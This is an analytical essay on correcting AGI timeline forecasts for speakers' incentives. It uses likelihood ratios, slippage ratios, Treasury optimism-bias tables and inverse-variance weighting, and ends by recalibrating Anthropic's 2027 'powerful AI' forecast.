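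Now suppose the announcement has the same wording, but outsiders will test the system next week, so the laboratory would make the announcement only 10% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 9, which raises the odds to 2.25 and the probability to 69%.

A prediction can be sincere and still uninformative. If an optimist would predict AGI by 2030 whatever the evidence showed, the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a listener should ignore it even though the optimist believes it.

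A forecaster can learn more from a boastful company's silence than from its announcements. The first laboratory would stay silent 10% of the time if it had the system and 40% of the time if it didn't. Silence is therefore four times as likely if the laboratory doesn't have the system, which lowers the probability that it does from 20% to about 6%.

A statement against a laboratory's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a laboratory's next model is a year behind schedule, and the laboratory then admits that it is. The laboratory might admit this 40% of the time if it were true and only 2% of the time if it were false. The admission is then 20 times as likely if the model is behind schedule, which raises the forecaster's probability from 30% to about 90%.

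But the statement has to be truly against the speaker's interest, and warnings of catastrophe may not be, since they can also attract investors. If a company would give such a warning 40% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and the warning raises a forecaster's probability that it is true from 30% to 46%.

Nobody has measured these percentages for AI companies, so a forecaster has to guess them from past announcements and try a range. In the first example, replacing the 60% with 45% gives a final probability of 33%, and replacing it with 80% gives 22%. The final probability changes by only 11 percentage points when the guess changes by 35. With either figure, the announcement should raise the forecaster's estimate a little.

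Several companies making the same claim shouldn't count as several independent pieces of evidence. Two announcements with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise a probability of 20% to 36% if they were independent. If the second company made its announcement only because the first had, the probability should stay at 27%, the level the first announcement raised it to.

### Slippage

For forecasts with dates, a forecaster can divide the time an event took by the time the speaker said it would take. A ratio of 2 means it took twice as long. Four of the forecasts and targets already scored illustrate this.

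| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated research intern | 11 months | 11 months, by its own measure | 1.0 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code, counting Anthropic's code broadly | 6 months | 7 to 14 months | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| SingularityNET: beta marketplace, counting from the token sale | 7 months | At least 14 months | At least 2 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human, counting from mid-2024 | 18 months | More than 29 months so far | More than 1.6 |

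The ratios depend partly on the scorer's choices. Amodei said three to six months, and the table uses six. If it had used three, his ratio would be between 2.3 and 4.7.

Musk's ratio is a lower bound because the event still hasn't happened. It will be 2 if such an AI arrives in mid-2027 and 5 if it arrives at the end of 2031. Leaving unmet forecasts out until the event happens makes the speaker look more accurate, because the least accurate forecasts take longest to settle.

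A hypothetical founder made five forecasts four years ago, each for two years ahead. Three came true, after two, three and four years, and the other two are still unmet. Dividing the actual time by the forecast time gives the three successes ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2, which average 1.5. The two unmet forecasts already have ratios of at least 2, so the median of all five is 2, however long those two end up taking. The median can be calculated this way as long as more than half the forecasts have come true.

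The median for the four forecasts in the table is between about 1.4 and 2.2. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and these are famous ones. Todd's comparison suggests a similar range of 1 to 3, since what company leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

A forecaster also has to keep the date that was first predicted. Someone who says every year that AGI is three years away never seems to miss by much if each new forecast replaces the last. If AGI still hasn't arrived after six years, the first forecast has a ratio of at least 2, but a scorer who kept only the latest forecast would miss that error.

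Ratios calculated from short-term forecasts may be too small to correct long-term ones. Companies that merged with SPACs met their longer-range projections less often than their shorter-range ones, and hardly any ten-year forecasts about AI have been settled for comparison.

### Reference classes

When a speaker has no track record, a forecaster can use the record of similar projects. The British government has done this for years because officials who plan public projects tend to underestimate how long the work will take and how much it will cost. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* lists percentages, based on a study of past projects, to add to an estimate.

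| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development, including software and "leading edge projects" | 10–54% | 10–200% |

The planner starts with the higher figure, the average overrun of past projects at an early stage of planning, and lowers it only when someone independent has verified that the planner has dealt with a known cause of delay. In HM Treasury's example, a specialist hospital is planned to take 28 months to build. Adding 39% gives about 39 months. The planners then deal with several causes of delay, for instance by considering only contractors who have built such a hospital before. Together these causes account for about 24% of the usual overrun, so the addition falls to 30% and the estimate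 to 36 months.

This rule would work well for claims from AI laboratories. When a laboratory says it has solved a problem on the way to AGI, the forecaster would reduce the correction only after outsiders had confirmed the result, however confident the laboratory was.

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), which sets out the government's current rules, tells planners to use their own organisation's past forecast errors first, or those of similar organisations, and to use the general percentages only if they have neither. A forecaster judging a laboratory's claims should look for evidence in the same order. If OpenAI has met its last five internal targets on time, the average overrun of government computer systems is a poor reason to add 54% to its schedule for the sixth.

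The method fits AGI badly in one respect. A planner could be confident that a new hospital would be finished because people had built hospitals before, but nobody has built AGI, and the percentages can't cover the chance that the whole approach fails. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of class. Large software projects usually run late, so a forecaster who used them would move an AGI date later. But outsiders who forecast AI's progress in mathematics in 2022 and 2025 expected it to take much longer than it did, so a forecaster who used their record would move the date earlier.

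### What insiders know

A forecaster needs some way to keep what insiders know while removing the sales pitch.

One approach is to weight each source by how far its past forecasts missed, after correcting for the usual slippage. If errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one divided by the square of the typical error. Suppose a laboratory's corrected forecast is that AI will handle month-long software projects in 14 months, and its forecasts of this kind typically miss by 3 months. Outsiders say 24 months and typically miss by 6. The laboratory's forecast should count four times as much, which gives

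(4 × 14 + 1 × 24) / 5 = 16 months.

For AGI itself, the laboratory's advantage might disappear, because its staff's knowledge is about the next year or two. Suppose the laboratory's corrected date is 6 years away but could easily be off by 10, since nobody knows how large the correction should be over such a long period. Outsiders say 15 years and are typically off by 5. The outsiders' forecast should then count four times as much as the laboratory's, which makes the combined forecast 13.2 years.

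Medical research suggests that funding distorts results less when researchers have fewer choices about how to run a study. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of many earlier reviews. In observational studies, which leave researchers many choices about whom to include and what to compare, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher when industry paid. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials. A forecaster should likewise worry less about a laboratory's incentive when someone else has set the test, the number of attempts and the passing score.

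Control of the data matters too. Barrios and colleagues described research findings to economists and members of the public, and then disclosed conflicts of interest. Trust fell by 52% when readers learned that a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company had given up that right. A $10,000 consulting fee lowered trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee lowered it by only 44%.

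Comparing what the same person tells different audiences can help separate a sales pitch from sincere optimism. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared analysts' recommendations with the earnings forecasts they issued at the same time. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should be too optimistic in both. One who wants small investors to buy has more reason to inflate the recommendation, which is what small investors follow. A forecaster could similarly compare an AI laboratory's public AGI date with the date in its hiring plans or internal budget. Outsiders rarely see these documents, though court cases sometimes make them public.

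### Discounting too much

A forecaster who has learned about all these biases may go too far. This can be worse than believing the claim.

Suppose a founder says there is a 60% chance that some milestone will arrive within a year, and the true chance is 40%. One listener accepts the 60%. Another dismisses it as hype and says 10%. Compared with someone who said 40%, the trusting listener loses on average

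0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.12 bits

per forecast. The cynic loses

0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.45 bits,

nearly four times as much. The cynic was further from the truth to begin with, and the scoring rule is especially hard on people who call something very unlikely before it happens.

People often discount too much because they correct for the same bias twice. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, disclosing a conflict lowered trust by 28% on average, but the researchers estimated that a paper with a conflict was worth 39% less than one without. The drop in trust was smaller because readers already suspected that some papers had conflicts and had applied part of the discount before the disclosure.

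A simplified calculation shows how this works. Say a paper without a conflict is worth 100 and one with a conflict is worth 61. The researchers found potential conflicts in 39% of papers in a leading economics journal. A reader who knows this but can't tell which papers are affected should value each at

0.61 × 100 + 0.39 × 61 ≈ 85.

A reader who learns that a particular paper has a conflict of interest should lower their estimate of its worth from 85 to 61, a 28% reduction. Taking 39% off the 85 would give 52, well below what the paper is worth.

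A reader can also correct an AGI date twice for the same bias. A forecasting site's users have all heard that chief executives exaggerate, and they allowed for it when they chose their dates. If they say seven years and a reader doubles this to 14 because "AI people always hype", the reader has corrected for a bias that the users had already removed. The slippage ratio and the Treasury's percentages also overlap, because both correct for the same tendency to be late. Multiplying a 24-month forecast by 1.5 for slippage gives 36 months, and adding another 54% for optimism gives 55 months.

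A speaker's financial interest alone makes a claim less informative, which moves its likelihood ratio closer to 1 but not below it. Some critics go further and treat such a claim as evidence of the opposite, so that if a company says AGI is close, it must be far away. Lowering a probability from 20% to 10% on hearing a claim requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.44, which means that the speaker would be more than twice as likely to make the claim if it were false than if it were true. This can happen when a company whose product has failed talks about AGI because it has nothing else to show, while a successful competitor talks about its sales. But the critic needs evidence of that pattern.

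### Sceptics, investors and people who keep score

Sceptics about AGI also have things to sell, such as books, newsletters and rival research programmes. Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence and, as Sarma and colleagues describe, has proposed a different kind of system. He was starting his own company when he left Meta, so he may gain if investors come to doubt the large laboratories. Neither that potential gain nor Amodei's shares are a reason to dismiss either man's argument.

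When someone would have said "AGI is nowhere near" every year since 2015, whatever AI could do, their claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the tireless optimist's. Sceptics' slippage ratios can fall below 1. If a sceptic said in 2025 that AI was ten years away from doing some task, and AI did it after one year, the sceptic's ratio is 0.1. A forecaster can correct that sceptic's next forecast by shortening it.

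Forecasts can also reflect habit rather than financial interest. Sarma and colleagues note that in Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of past predictions, people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction, although the data were limited. If someone said 20 years in 2005 and 20 years again in 2025, a listener learns very little from the second forecast about what changed in between.

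A forecaster can also calculate a likelihood ratio for investment. Sarma and colleagues report that large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. But a company might spend heavily on AI even if it thought AGI was unlikely, because it would be ruined if a competitor built AGI first. If the chance of a company spending this much were 95% when AGI was near and 70% when it wasn't, the ratio would be about 1.4, less than the 1.5 for the boastful laboratory's announcement.

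Prediction markets reward accuracy, but people with shares in AI companies can bet in them too. In markets with few traders, such as those on distant dates, a rich shareholder could move the price to make AGI look closer, and the loss on the bet might be small compared with the gain on their shares.

Like stock analysts, evaluators depend on the companies they assess. An evaluator may need early access to a model, and a company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. A forecaster should therefore check whether the company paid for the test, saw the questions or could stop publication. An evaluator can turn down such an arrangement, whereas a founder can hardly avoid owning shares. *Nothing to Declare*, a study in *Psychological Science*, found that mandatory disclosure can help when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. Requiring evaluators to publish their terms might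 therefore do more good than requiring founders to disclose their shares.

Companies that track AI progress commercially promise to avoid the fundraising incentive. In *Frontier Watch*, Caruso (2026) calls his estimate of how far away superintelligence is "incentive-isolated". It combines public evidence about AI models with experts' judgement into one number between 0 and 1, where 1 is the threshold of superintelligence. The company behind it, Q16, doesn't build AI models, but it sells a version of the analysis. Caruso discloses this and argues that it gives Q16 a reason to be accurate.

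That argument would be stronger if customers could tell whether the number was accurate. Nobody can check a reading of 0.4 on the way to superintelligence as they would check yesterday's weather forecast, because the end point has no precise definition. Subscribers may stay because the number is interesting or confirms what they think. Q16 also gains if people distrust the laboratories' own statements, and it gives that distrust as the reason for the product. Caruso is open about many of the weaknesses, and the first full panel of experts was still being assembled when he wrote in July 2026. Publishing dated predictions of benchmark scores alongside the index would give outsiders forecasts they could check.

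Sarma and colleagues recommend having several forecasting institutions, spread across universities, civil society and governments, that are independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own report shows how hard full independence is. It relied on philanthropic money, and most of it was drafted by language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, companies with a stake in its conclusions. Nothing suggests that these ties changed the conclusions.

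Forecasters should also check themselves and their friends for conflicts of interest, because people apparently notice conflicts more readily in someone else's field than in their own. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, economists who study industrial competition were less troubled than financial economists by a paper from a paid expert witness in a competition case, but more troubled by a financial consultant's paper on a trading strategy.

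### Anthropic's forecast, corrected

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. A forecaster can take March 2027 as the date, which makes the predicted wait 24 months, and allow until July 2027 before judging the prediction wrong, as Greenblatt does.

Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of powerful AI by July 2027 at 10% before hearing Anthropic's forecast. If powerful AI was coming by then, Anthropic's staff would probably have seen signs of it, so perhaps there was an 80% chance that the company would make such a forecast. If it wasn't, the chance was still high, say 50%, because Amodei had already been saying similar things and the company regularly needed money. The ratio of these two chances is 1.6, which raises the forecaster's 10% to 15%. A similar remark made in private by an engineer about to leave the company might have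 justified a larger increase.

Multiplying the 24 months by the median slippage of 1.4 to 2.2 gives 34 to 53 months, or a date between January 2028 and August 2029. Todd's upper figure of 3 would give March 2031. The Treasury's highest addition for development projects gives 37 months, or April 2028. The Treasury figure is a useful check on the first range, but adding it on top would count the same optimism twice.

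Different parts of the forecast probably need different corrections. Anthropic could see its own models learning to program, and its forecasts about programming were only somewhat early. It had much less inside knowledge about how soon AI could do ordinary office work or choose good research projects, and AI is further behind on both. Powerful AI needs all of these abilities, so it can't arrive before the last of them does. That favours the later part of the range, 2029 or after, over early 2028.

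The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Progress clearly hasn't stalled, but no score on the index corresponds to powerful AI, so general measures like this one don't show how close it is.

By December 2026, the 15% for July 2027 looks too high, given the evidence about office work and research and the seven months left. A forecaster who has taken these into account does not need to subtract more because Anthropic sells shares. Greenblatt's 6%, from November 2025, already allowed for the company's optimism, so a reader who starts from his figure needs to update it on the year's results but not adjust again for the incentive.

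If July 2027 passes without powerful AI, the slippage ratio for Anthropic's forecast will be at least 28/24, or about 1.2. A ratio of 1.2 is at the low end of the company's own record and would be compatible with powerful AI arriving in 2028, in 2035 or never, though sceptics will probably call it a refutation.
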